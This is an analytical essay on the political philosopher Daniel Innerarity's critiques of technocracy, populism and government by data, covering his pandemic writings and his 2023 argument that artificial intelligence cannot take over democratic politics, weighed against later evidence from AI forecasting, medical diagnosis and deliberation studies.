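# Daniel Innerarity's critique of technocracy and of government by data

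## Experts, populists and complexity: the argument before 2020

Daniel Innerarity (born 1959) is a Spanish political philosopher who holds a chair in artificial intelligence and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence. He opposes the idea that experts, or more recently computers, can settle the conflicts that make up politics. People in a democracy disagree about their society's goals as well as the means of reaching them, and technical knowledge helps mainly with the means.

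Innerarity came to artificial intelligence late, after working for most of his career on democracy in general, as a professor of political philosophy and researcher at the University of the Basque Country and as director of the Instituto de Gobernanza Democrática. The sociologist Eguzki Urteaga (2020), in a review of *Política para perplejos*, lists further training in Germany, Switzerland and Italy, visiting posts at the Sorbonne, the London School of Economics and Georgetown, and Spain's national essay prize. Innerarity also writes newspaper columns, and this shows in his books, which move fast, often use paradoxes and cite many authors in passing.

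Technocracy is government in which experts' technical judgement, rather than elected politics, settles public decisions. A related idea is technological solutionism, the belief that social and political problems are technical and have technical solutions. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, popularised the term in 2013. Both encourage depoliticisation, which means removing a question from public dispute by presenting it as having a single correct or neutral answer. A finance minister depoliticises pensions by saying that, given the numbers, there is no choice about them. The numbers may well be right, but somebody still has to choose between higher contributions and lower benefits.

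Two more terms come from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. A decision has input legitimacy when its authority comes from citizens who took part in it or authorised it, and output legitimacy when its authority comes from good results. A referendum that approves a ruinous plan has input legitimacy but very little output legitimacy, while the reverse is true of a benevolent despot who builds good flood defences.

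### From knowledge to perplexity, 2011 to 2018

In *La democracia del conocimiento* ("The democracy of knowledge"), Innerarity (2011) treated knowledge more as something people use to live together than as a reflection of objective truth, which made it a political subject for him from early on. Innerarity (2020) referred back to the book when he claimed that public bodies will not solve their main problems until they can generate the knowledge they need, and that data become knowledge only when somebody interprets them.

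Innerarity (2014) pairs technocrats with populists in *Democracia sin política* ("Democracy without politics"), an article written after Spain's 15-M protests and the Occupy movement. He thought that citizens' power to protest, block projects and throw governments out worked fairly well, but that politics, the work of turning many incompatible demands into a programme, worked badly. Protesters can stop the privatisation of a hospital, he pointed out, and the country still has no health policy. His diagnosis reversed that of many critics at the time, who held that Western countries had become "post-democratic", with elites deciding and citizens watching.

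He then argued that technocrats and radical democrats both depoliticise decisions. Campaigners against big infrastructure projects often present their case as fact and common sense, above ideology, as technocrats have always done. Both camps would leave the decision to whoever possesses the objective truth, whether experts or the people. Both also favour yes-or-no choices because they look transparent, although such choices exclude every position in between. Innerarity concluded that a divide between populists and technocrats now cuts across the one between left and right, so populism and technocracy each have left-wing and right-wing versions.

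This is probably his most original claim in these years, though he supports it with illustrations rather than a study of how protesters reason. A campaigner who says that a tunnel will drain the local aquifer is stating a fact, which does not amount to trying to end the argument about whether to build it.

*Política para perplejos* ("Politics for the perplexed"), which Innerarity wrote at Georgetown after the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump, adds a more settled view of experts. As Urteaga reports it, Innerarity holds that the complexity of the world makes experts inevitable, and that we will go on needing them even though they continually disappoint us. On this view, the popular will should have the last word but not be the only voice, and governments should take expert judgement into account without submitting to it. The book also contains a first complaint about big data, which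 Innerarity describes as a revolution of correlations without causes and data without theory. He later extended that complaint to algorithms.

### The diagnosis of 2020

Innerarity (2020) brought these arguments together in *Una teoría de la democracia compleja* ("A theory of complex democracy"), published in January 2020, weeks before a pandemic that would test it. The book opens with the claim that the main threat to democracy is simplicity, ahead of violence, corruption or inefficiency.

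Innerarity begins by arguing that political concepts such as sovereignty and representation took shape in societies that were smaller, more uniform and less connected than ours. Rousseau could write in 1772 that small states prosper because their rulers see for themselves the harm people do and the good that needs doing. Nobody can observe a financial system that way, because its behaviour depends on thousands of actors, and someone who understands each of them may still fail to predict what they will do together.

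He then turns to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, held that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it has to handle. A heater with only an on-off switch, for example, cannot control humidity. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued similarly that a social system's internal complexity must be adequate to that of its surroundings. Innerarity infers that no single centre can govern a complex society, whether it is a Central Committee, Google or the experts. Whatever their intentions, he adds, the way they process information cannot match the values, knowledge and intelligence scattered through the population.

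Politicians under this strain resort to simplifications, most importantly technocracy and populism. Technocrats pursue effectiveness by technical criteria alone and neglect their duty to win consent and legitimacy. Populists follow whatever the people want today without asking whether it will work, and they govern badly because they ignore complexity. *Obituaries of democracy*, a later essay in the journal IDEES, describes the same split as one between "solutionism", the demand for expert answers, and "expressionism", the demand for recognition. In *Repensar conceptos, renovar la democracia*, another later text, Innerarity traces the split to a collapse of mutual trust between elites and everyone else.

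Innerarity's diagnosis ends with the claim that each side eventually loses what it tried to keep. Policies need public authority to work, so technocrats who drop consent also lose effectiveness. Voters want results, so populists who ignore feasibility let down the people they speak for. Innerarity therefore thinks the contrast between input and output legitimacy is useful for analysis but too crude to be treated as a choice between the two. He proposes to join them in a popular demand for results, in which citizens expect governments to deliver and also decide, through democratic procedures, what counts as having delivered.

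Innerarity's remedy is complex democracy, whose concepts and institutions match the complexity of the society it governs. It combines elections, courts, expert advice, negotiation and protest so that each corrects the excesses of the others. He borrows a joke from the novelist Robert Musil, that a sane person has every mental illness and a mad person has only one. A simplified democracy resembles the mad person because it elevates one procedure, such as following the instant will of the people or relying on the promised effectiveness of experts, and rejects the rest.

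The principle Innerarity borrows from cybernetics supports his argument less than he suggests. Ashby's principle concerns how many responses a regulator has, not where they come from, so a civil service with many specialised agencies might have plenty of variety without elections. Innerarity's own historical example suggests the same. He cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who considered the British Parliament before the Industrial Revolution the greatest concentration of intelligence among Europe's institutions because of all the reports it received, though only a small minority of Britons could vote for it.

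In a hostile review of *Una teoría de la democracia compleja*, Juan Fernando Segovia (2021) asked whether "complexity" is itself a simplification, one tidy scheme that claims to capture everything. Much of the review is mockery, and Segovia writes with some sympathy for the classical praise of simple governments such as monarchy, but the question is fair. Innerarity holds that the right mixture of discussion and decision depends on the issue and the historical moment. That is sensible, but it gives little help to someone who has to judge whether a particular regulator is too independent.

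### Why he is no enemy of experts

In the 2020 book, Innerarity argues that most of the problems governments face call for more and better knowledge and cannot be solved by political will or authority alone. Because that knowledge is dispersed across society, he wants governments to organise themselves to learn from it instead of assuming that they already have the best view.

Innerarity also does not want the people to decide everything directly. He closed his 2014 article by defending indirect democracy, by which he meant representation, delegation for a limited time with accountability at the end, and regulatory, arbitral and judicial authorities that can resist the opinion of the moment. He thought that without some distance from the voters, governments could not always tell them the truth. He even defends some secrecy. When Italy's Five Star Movement insisted in 2013 on livestreaming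 its coalition talks with the Democratic Party, everybody understood that there would be no agreement. His rule of thumb is as much delegation and anticipation as necessary, and as much verification as possible.

Innerarity repeatedly uses finance as an example. He observes that regulators have to rely on expert knowledge from the firms they regulate. They also supervised institutions one at a time while the interaction between those institutions stayed opaque, and he blames much of the failure to govern global finance on this. Those with the legitimacy to govern know too little and depend on experts who lack that legitimacy. He had already complained in 2018 that experts kept imposing their economic recipes as if unaware of how these had recently failed. In 2020 he wrote that treating austerity as a cure for everything was as inadequate as believing the same of participation.

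Innerarity's view of supranational bodies such as the European Union is equally mixed. He admits that many have acted technocratically and moved decisions further from citizens. But they exist because states could not supply certain goods alone, most obviously peace in Europe.

The financial case is good evidence that experts have limits and conflicts of interest, but not evidence that voters would have regulated the banks better.

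### The case for rule by the competent

Innerarity's premises also create a problem for his own position, because if finance is too complicated for its regulators, it is surely too complicated for the electorate. The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that distributes political power according to knowledge. According to the IDEES essay, Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) divides voters into "hobbits", who have little information and little interest, and "hooligans", who have a lot of information and strong prejudices. On this account, people have a right to competent government, and an ignorant electorate violates that right by imposing bad decisions on everyone else. Epistocrats of this sort treat democracy as a tool and judge it by its results.

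Innerarity concedes much of Brennan's argument. He writes of a "democracy of the incompetent", doubts that more education would help much, and accepts that self-government is impossible if people cannot choose reasonably. He therefore cannot answer Brennan by claiming that voters are competent.

Innerarity does answer that nobody knows how to identify the best rulers, and that even if we could, nothing would guarantee that their decisions were the best. This works against rule by a small elite, but an epistocrat like Brennan only has to show that giving extra weight to informed voters would improve decisions somewhat, and no system offers guarantees. Innerarity has a better point in a finding he takes from the political scientist John Zaller, that the most attentive citizens tend to follow party and ideology, so a test of political knowledge might select the partisan voters Brennan calls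 "hooligans".

He also uses the epistemic argument for democracy, which holds that democracy is justified because it tends to find better answers than other systems. Democracies draw on many sources of information, encourage criticism and put time limits on power, so they can correct mistakes. On this view, ordinary people who disagree can together reach wiser answers than any of them could alone. The IDEES essay illustrates the point with a thought experiment by Robert Geyer and Samir Rihani, who imagine replacing the governors of the Bank of England with a room full of monkeys. The damage would be smaller than we expect, because governing depends mostly on rules, checks and routines.

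The monkey story is a good one, but odd for a critic of technocracy to tell. The Bank of England sets interest rates without direct control by voters, and a technocrat could accept the story's moral in full. The story supports careful institutional design, which may or may not be democratic. When Innerarity calls democracy epistemically unbeatable, he gives reasons why it should do well but barely compares how different systems have done.

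His remaining answer does not depend on results. "Democracy requires knowledge, but is justified by ignorance", he writes, and its final justification is freedom rather than truth. Citizens who lose a vote can still regard the decision as theirs if the process excluded nobody, left time for argument and allows a later majority to reopen the matter. He runs together two claims, that experts cannot know enough to rule and that they would lack the authority to rule even if they did. No amount of evidence that experts decide well would refute the second.

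It does not make the evidence irrelevant, though. Engelken-Jorge, in *Tecnocracia, Derecho a la Justificación y Democracia Epistémica*, draws on the philosopher Rainer Forst to argue that technocratic practices violate citizens' autonomy, but adds that Forst says too little about the quality of decisions, where technocrats have good arguments. Brennan would likewise say that power over other people requires competence. Innerarity's best reply is to ask what the competence is for. Any test for voters has to assume which problems matter and what would count as solving them, and people disagree politically about both. This reply seems right, and it defeats the idea that experts could choose a society's aims, but it leaves open how much they should control once somebody else has chosen them.

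Independent agencies are a harder case for Innerarity than Brennan's epistocracy, because he accepts them. A parliament can set a central bank's goal, let specialists pursue it and change the law if it dislikes the outcome, which fits his rule about delegation and verification quite well. He objects to handling what he calls the contract between generations in this way. Climate policy and pensions need institutions outside the electoral cycle, but they also transfer burdens from some people to others, so he thinks attempts to depoliticise them through agencies are bound to fail. Yet central banks shift burdens too. A central bank that brings inflation down quickly puts some people out of work and protects other people's savings. That is a political choice by Innerarity's test, even though his defence of regulators would allow it to be delegated. His rule of "as much verification as possible"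 leaves open who should review such a decision, how often, and on what grounds they could overturn it.

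## Experts and data in the pandemic, 2020 to 2022

Spain went into lockdown in March 2020, about two months after *Una teoría de la democracia compleja* appeared. Innerarity spent the confinement with his family in an isolated house in a Navarrese village, where journalists kept asking him what he made of events. In the preface to *Pandemocracia*, dated 14 April, Innerarity (2020) explains that many of the book's short texts began as replies to them. He was not flattered by the attention, writing that people turn to a philosopher to make sense of a situation only after everyone better qualified has failed.

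Innerarity says the crisis also forced him to check whether his theory of democracy fitted the society that the emergency had exposed. He does not claim that events proved him right, but he is satisfied that his framework explained them fairly well. A month is a short time for such a check, and in the preface he names no event that would have counted against the theory, so *Pandemocracia* is better read as an application of the earlier book than as a test of it.

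### What the experts could not settle

In *Daniel Innerarity*, an interview published by La Marea that April, Innerarity described the pandemic as unknown territory for experts and politicians alike. He said their decisions were therefore partly improvised experiments, and many would be mistaken. *Un análisis de la COVID-19 más allá de la dimensión sanitaria* (Crespo Alcázar, 2021) quotes the book's central remark on the subject, that the crisis raised the value of expert knowledge but also showed how far it fell short of the decisions to be made, which remained a kind of bet however well informed they were.

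Innerarity told the journalist Paula Escobar (2021) that populism had lost ground because the pandemic had restored respect for things populists despise, including specialist knowledge. If anything, he had expected too little of the specialists. In a 2020 interview on the website Sur, he warned that a vaccine might never arrive, as had happened with AIDS, but regulators approved the first ones that December.

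Innerarity thought knowledge fell short partly because governments had to protect several things at once. He compared them to a circus clown who keeps plates spinning and has to let one fall. He told La Marea that public health came first, but that the economy, schooling and culture also needed protection, and a minister who favoured one knew this would badly damage another.

Suppose a government had to decide in May 2020 whether to reopen primary schools before the summer. Epidemiologists could estimate how many extra infections and deaths would follow. Education researchers could estimate how much reading and arithmetic children would lose in two more months at home, and which children would lose most. Even perfect estimates would not determine how to weigh deaths against lost schooling. That is a political judgement, for which epidemiologists have no special training. In practice the estimates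 were rough, so the government also had to choose whether it would rather risk opening too early or too late.

Innerarity was therefore irritated when a group of Spanish scientists told politicians in a manifesto, in effect, "you have the power, but we have the knowledge". He told Garcés (2022), in *Conversación con Daniel Innerarity*, that the politicians had less power than the manifesto implied and the scientists less knowledge. This was probably the manifesto discussed in an October 2020 blog post by a doctor, *En la salud ustedes mandan pero no* (doctorcasado, 2020). The post reports that 55 scientific societies had criticised how the national and regional governments were managing the pandemic. The doctor agreed with some of their points, but added that health professionals did not know much about pandemics either.

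Innerarity developed the objection in a lecture at the University of Turku. In *Valta ja tieto tietämättömyyden yhteiskunnassa* ("Power and knowledge in the society of ignorance"), Innerarity (2024) argues that the signatories overlooked disagreement among experts. Epidemiologists probably recommended more sweeping lockdowns than economists or education researchers would have, and somebody had to decide between them. The signatories also seemed to assume that politics would become unnecessary once governments carried out what science recommended. Innerarity uses "epistemocracy" for the wider belief that knowledge can settle political differences. Unlike technocracy, epistemocracy need not put any particular group in charge.

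The scientists could reasonably have replied that a person can criticize a government for acting late or ignoring good evidence without claiming to know how much a school term is worth.

Innerarity also blames epistemocracy for some of the denial of science that spread during the pandemic. He argues that when politicians present a policy as the only one the facts allow, people who dislike it can oppose it only by disputing the facts. He would respond by reopening the political choice, since insisting harder on the truth tends not to work. This explanation is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how much of the denial it accounts for. Conspiracy theories also flourished in Brazil and the United States, where the presidents quarrelled openly with their own health experts.

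### Does efficient rule need democracy?

In the passages Crespo Alcázar quotes, Innerarity rejects China as a model for managing a crisis, because other places had confined their populations without giving up democratic values. China's lockdown of Wuhan had suggested to some observers that a government could manage a crisis better without elections or a free press. Innerarity accepts that an emergency justifies unusual powers, but he thinks pluralism continues during a state of alarm and only its competitive side pauses.

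This put him at odds with the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who had written of "the invention of an epidemic" as a pretext for permanent emergency rule. In the interview in Sur, Innerarity replied that democratic constitutions allow exceptions but limit their subject and duration. The states of alarm that European governments declared applied only to the fight against covid, had an end date and created no new crimes, but Hungary's emergency regime met none of those conditions.

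So far the argument shows that a democracy can act fast. Innerarity also uses the epistemic argument for democracy against authoritarian systems, which he calls inefficient because they cut off the information that criticism and protest provide. He says China tries to make up for this missing information with big data and artificial intelligence, but surveillance of a submissive population cannot replace open disagreement. Again, he hardly compares results, and he suspects that the true Chinese figures may stay hidden for a long time, in which case nobody can use them to show that China did worse. His separate claim about the authority to rule does not depend on such figures.

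### Who gets counted

Innerarity (2021), in *La pandemia de los datos* ("The pandemic of data"), calls covid the first "data-driven pandemic", a phrase he also used as the title of an English paper that year. Governments announced infections, hospital occupancy and deaths every day, and journalists repeated them. He acknowledges that numbers simplify a frightening situation and help a government justify restrictions, but he attacks two assumptions behind "dataism", the belief that quantification produces truth.

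The pandemic cast doubt on the belief that enough data will give a complete picture. Data were scarce and fragmented because each country collected them according to its own health policies, and even the number of deaths was uncertain. Where figures were plentiful, they did not necessarily help. Innerarity doubts that daily maps and charts enabled people to distinguish mortality, the share of a population that dies, from lethality, the share of infected people who die. Many could not see why deaths were rising while infections fell, which happens because people die weeks after catching the virus. In *Data deprivations, data gaps and digital divides*, Naudé and Vinuesa similarly warn that too much data can make data less valuable, and that predictions can cause overreaction and herd behaviour.

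The other assumption is that data are neutral, but even accurate pandemic figures depended on officials' decisions about whom to test and which deaths to count. A "case" in 2020 usually meant a positive test, so a region that tested only hospital patients would report far fewer cases than one that also tested their families, even if the virus had spread equally in both. Public Health England at first counted everyone who had tested positive and later died, whatever the cause and however long afterwards. In August 2020 the British government switched to counting deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which lowered the official total by more than 5,000.

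Innerarity is most concerned with the people such decisions leave out. He argues that mass outbreaks among seasonal farm workers, prisoners and care home residents came as a surprise because health authorities had planned for a standard person with a standard home and job. Contact-tracing apps had the same problem. Their designers assumed that users had digital skills and an up-to-date smartphone, and undocumented migrants had reason to fear that the authorities would identify them. The people missing from the data were often those most exposed to infection, so general recommendations did not work for the people who needed them most.

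This is the strongest part of his critique, and it concerns public health as much as justice. It also complicates his attack on quantity, because the improvement he cites involved more data. Reports in Britain began to mention the ethnicity of people who died, which gave officials better information for prevention. He also wants authorities to count people without insurance or residence permits, some of whom avoid being counted for the reason he has given. He does not say how a state could earn enough of their trust to count them.

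Saying that data are not "neutral" can also mean either that someone chose what to count or that the count is wrong. Choosing to count deaths within 28 days reflects a judgement about what matters, but the resulting count can still be accurate or inaccurate. Innerarity does not deny this, but he objects to treating an accurate figure as if nobody had chosen what to count. He proposes that governments first ask what they need to decide and then which data that requires. In *Data Science in Times of Pan(dem)ic*, Leonelli (2020) similarly argues that data scientists should spend time questioning how their work might be used, even in an emergency.

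In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report for UNESCO, Innerarity (2024) extended the point from epidemics to government in general. The information a government has influences which problems it takes up. He distinguishes the people who generate data, those who can store them, and the much smaller group who know how to exploit them, and argues that power moves towards this last group as administrations rely more on data. Publishing a database does little to change that, because most citizens lack the skill or resources to analyse it. He also concedes that data offer some objectivity in a polarised time, a point conceded more reluctantly in the pandemic paper.

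### Deciding without knowing enough

If more data cannot remove uncertainty, governments have to act under it. Innerarity (2022), in *La sociedad del desconocimiento* ("The society of ignorance"), starts by observing that people have never needed or distrusted knowledge so much. Some of the confusion is deliberate, as when oil companies published studies to cast doubt on climate change. He worries more about ignorance that is nobody's fault. Every discovery or technology brings new unknowns, such as side effects that nobody can yet foresee.

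Innerarity argues that as a society's collective knowledge grows, each individual can check less of it. A reader of vaccine trials could in principle repeat them, but in practice has to trust the scientists, and does not know whom to believe when they disagree in public. The useful question is therefore whether a person's trust is reasonable. He refuses to treat sceptics as stupid, partly because the size of current problems makes everybody ignorant.

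He adds that some problems, perhaps the most important, have no solution and can only be postponed, reformulated or endured. This goes against technological solutionism, and it describes the years of living with covid quite well. But a government could misuse the idea to excuse its own failures, such as neglecting to buy protective equipment.

Innerarity's advice for acting under ignorance is less developed than his diagnosis. He recommends what the science scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls "technologies of humility", institutional ways of allowing for what nobody can predict or control. These include bringing in several points of view and stating the value judgements hidden in technical decisions. *Pandemocracia* also proposes a rule for individuals, modelled on Kant, that they should not make a catastrophe more likely merely because they cannot see it coming. The rule works well for someone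 deciding whether to go to a party with a cough, but it does not help a minister decide whether to close schools, since either choice could lead to disaster.

### Conflicts of values or plain mistakes?

Innerarity gives most weight to choices in which every option requires a sacrifice, but much of the harm may have had a simpler cause. Levine (2021), in *Data, social sciences, and health resilience*, blames the poor response largely on decision makers who did not use the expertise of social scientists or gather the data needed for a careful response.

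The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, offers a fuller test. In its first report, in July 2024, the Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, under an outdated strategy from 2011, and that groupthink had weakened the advice ministers received. In its report on political decisions, in November 2025, it described the response as "too little, too late". According to modelling the Inquiry cited, a lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half of the total. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the delay plainly led to many deaths.

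Very few people, whatever their views on liberty or the economy, would have accepted that many deaths for one more week without restrictions. In the first wave, at least in Britain, errors of fact and slow use of evidence seem to have done more harm than any conflict of values. Innerarity partly recognised this in two remarks that have little to do with values. In April 2020 he told La Marea that most practical mistakes came from a lack of knowledge, either because nobody had tried to obtain it or because it was out of reach. Two years later, with climate change as his main example, he told Garcés that democracies usually know what to do but are slow to do it.

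The British record is also a problem for his claim that open societies expose their errors. Britain had a free press and a parliamentary opposition, yet the flawed influenza plan remained in place for nine years. Freedom to criticise is not enough if nobody with influence examines the plan, though one country's record cannot show that autocracies do better.

The Inquiry supports Innerarity on another point. It found that the government's scientific advisers worked well and fast, but that ministers made their advice less useful by failing to state clear objectives. Advisers cannot tell a government which measures are sufficient unless they know whether it wants to suppress a virus or only keep hospitals from overflowing.

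Value conflicts also became harder to avoid once vaccines existed. In his conversation with Garcés, Innerarity wondered whether rich countries should have given their own citizens one dose fewer and sent the doses saved to poorer countries, which might even have prevented the omicron variant. Virologists can investigate whether it would have, but they cannot determine how much a government owes to people abroad who cannot vote for it.

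## Can a machine do the work of politics? The argument of 2023

During the pandemic Innerarity argued that better data and better experts could not have made a government's decisions for it. Innerarity (2023) extends the argument to machines in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*. He is replying to people who expect artificial intelligence to run politics one day, whether they look forward to it or dread it. Most of them admit that current systems cannot do this, but assume that better data or more computing power will eventually make it possible. Innerarity thinks no amount of progress will. He insists that his point is that machines are unable to do the work, not that they are morally forbidden to.

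The article concerns algorithmic governance, the use of automated, data-processing systems to prepare or take public decisions. Innerarity does not reject it wholesale. He calls algorithms a great tool where a decision needs a lot of data or precise measurement, and objects when they take over questions about a society's values and goals. His argument has four steps:

1. Political decisions, in the part of them that is strictly political, are ambiguous, uncertain and contingent.
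2. Algorithms need problems that somebody has already defined and sorted into clear categories. This belongs to their nature, so it will stay true however far the technology develops.
3. Human beings handle ambiguous and uncertain situations fairly well, especially through democratic institutions that allow criticism and revision.
4. Algorithms therefore cannot take over politics without making its decisions worse.

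Suppose a city council has to decide whether to close a shopping street to cars. The decision is uncertain because nobody knows how many customers the shops would lose. It is ambiguous because people disagree about whether the problem is traffic, children's health or the survival of small shops. And it is contingent, in Innerarity's sense, because the council could reasonably go either way even after reading every study. He stresses contingency most. He writes that politics begins when we know everything that can be known, have consulted the experts and used every available technique, and it is still not fully clear what to do.

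The word "impossible" in the title is stronger than the thesis. Innerarity accepts that a government could hand its decisions to an AI, but he denies that the AI could make them better. He therefore thinks a takeover would be an "inappropriate substitution" that led to bad decisions on the central issues. He is also inconsistent about how firm this limit is. In the article's abstract he offers only a forecast, that a takeover of political logic does not seem likely, but in the body he says the limit holds whatever stage the technology reaches. To support the second claim, he needs to explain why every kind of machine must have this limit.

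Innerarity presents algorithms as the successors of the experts in older forms of technocracy. Both are supposed to provide exact and indisputable criteria, and he thinks a democracy should expose both to public criticism. He argues that we would be foolish to hand politics over to software after refusing to hand it over to experts. The comparison is reasonable, but it creates a problem for his argument. An epidemiologist copes with ambiguity about as well as other people do, and Innerarity still does not want her to govern. If experts and machines are unfit to settle politics for the same reason, that reason cannot be a defect that only machines have.

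### How Innerarity describes machines

The article supports its claim about algorithms mainly by describing how they work. Innerarity says algorithms decide easily when they can follow "if… then" rules that clearly link an input to an output. A program that pays a benefit to everyone with an income below a threshold works this way. He adds that AI treats the world as a set of facts from which it deduces conclusions, and checks whether the deduction is correct without regard to context. He thinks that because computers work with zeros and ones, even their probabilities end up as yes-or-no answers, and they miss anything vague or hard to formalise.

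He also appeals to the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. If a robot moves a box, the program needs a rule that implies the box is now somewhere else. But it also needs to conclude that the walls are still white, the door is still shut, and everything else the move didn't affect is unchanged, and nobody can write a separate rule for each of these facts.

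Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how any reasoner can tell which facts matter to what it is doing. Daniel Dennett, whom Innerarity cites, imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot works through the consequences of pulling out the battery's wagon, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that this will not change the colour of the walls. Dennett's engineers then build a robot that first separates the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, and the bomb goes off while it is still sorting. Innerarity infers that a machine cannot spot a problem outside its defined field or tell what matters in a new situation. Politics, by contrast, consists largely of responding to things nobody foresaw.

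His other example is that a child can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number. He suggests that people decide well with little information because for most of history they had to.

He put the same idea more simply in *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 interview for the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. By common sense he means the ability to grasp a situation and fill in missing information. Machines lack it, he said, and "everything has to be spelled out for them". In his example, migrants who did not know the language well made a mistake, and an algorithm in a Dutch benefits system treated it as fraud. He thought a human would have understood immediately.

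The Dutch case does not show this. Officials reviewed many of the applications the algorithm had flagged and demanded full repayment from families over small errors. The parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2020 also blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges. Many people had looked at those files, or at the law behind them, without using the common sense they had.

### What machines could do by late 2026

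Several of these descriptions were already out of date in 2023. Innerarity submitted the article in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but systems that learn from examples were common by then. Developers train a language model on a huge body of text, adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts the text well, rather than writing rules for its answers. How the model treats a word depends heavily on the words around it. Binary hardware doesn't force binary answers either. A digital photograph consists of zeros and ones and still shows shades of grey, and a forecasting program can give a 63% chance of rain. Innerarity's 2018 complaint that big data offers correlations without causes was more accurate, and it is hard to reconcile with his later description of machines that deduce everything from rules.

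The example of the cat is also dated. A general-purpose model shown two pictures of an unfamiliar object can now often recognise it in a third. Innerarity could reply that the model saw far more images during training than any child sees, and people probably do still learn from less. But the child has also spent years looking at things, and a government choosing between advisers would care more about how well they handle a new case than about how much they had to study first.

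Forecasting is a better test because it requires people and machines to judge under uncertainty. On the website Metaculus, both assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but these scores do not suggest that humans have a special ability to judge under uncertainty that machines lack.

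In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

Governments, however, mostly need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to the shops if the council closes the street, compared with what will happen if it does not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Cities that close streets may already have thriving centres, so their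 shops might do well after a closure even if the closure did not help. Innerarity's old complaint about correlations without causes still applies here, although human forecasters can make the same mistake.

Medical diagnosis tests whether a machine can work out what it needs to know. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The system, or a doctor, chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals information on request. Microsoft published results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), its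 system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The cases were simulated, and the physicians worked alone, without the specialists they might have called in. The study also did not measure whether patients would get better. But the system was not given a tidy multiple-choice question, as earlier medical systems often were. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The system had to decide what to ask next with most of the information missing, which is close to what Innerarity means by common sense.

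The frame problem has lost much of its force for a similar reason. A language model does not need a list of everything that an action leaves unchanged. When asked how to get a piano out of a flat, it will mention the stairs and ignore the colour of the walls. Such systems still miss things that matter. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent lost track of where it had stored login details. People also have lapses of this kind, which differ from the paralysis that Dennett imagined.

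Politics itself is harder to test, but one study came fairly close. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) described a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on disputed questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted several statements that the group might share, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one likely to do best. Members then criticised that statement and the system revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were not professionals, which makes the comparison easier for the machine. The views within groups also tended to move closer together.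 In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, members of the same team suggested that such tools could let many more people take part in deliberation, though they thought much testing remained.

In 2014 Innerarity had described politics as the work of turning many incompatible demands into a programme. The Habermas Machine did a small part of that work, in ordinary language and on contested aims. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that algorithms can solve only problems that somebody can translate into mathematical code. But people can agree to a paragraph about the voting age without giving anything up, whereas a party programme has to divide a budget, which leaves some people worse off.

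So machines no longer need clear categories, complete information or fully spelled-out instructions. But one of Innerarity's points still holds. In each of these tests, people chose the problem and decided what would count as success. Metaculus supplied the questions, the medical cases came with a known diagnosis, and researchers picked the topics for discussion. A language model can suggest five ways of looking at the council's street and question whether the council has asked the right thing, but somebody still has to choose between those views.

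### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who take AI's abilities seriously, raise a more current version of Innerarity's doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. Forecasting and diagnosis are verifiable tasks, since an event either happens or does not and a case has an expected diagnosis. On this view, we can infer little from progress on these tasks about work that lacks such a check.

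Their first evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

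Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have favoured approaches like their own. Still, the result is what we would expect if current systems are better at carrying out a task than at working out what the task should be, which is roughly Innerarity's distinction. But it doesn't show that no technology could close the gap, as he claims. Kapoor and colleagues describe a gap that existed in 2026, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests with newer models. A 20-point gap in forecasting almost disappeared within about a year.

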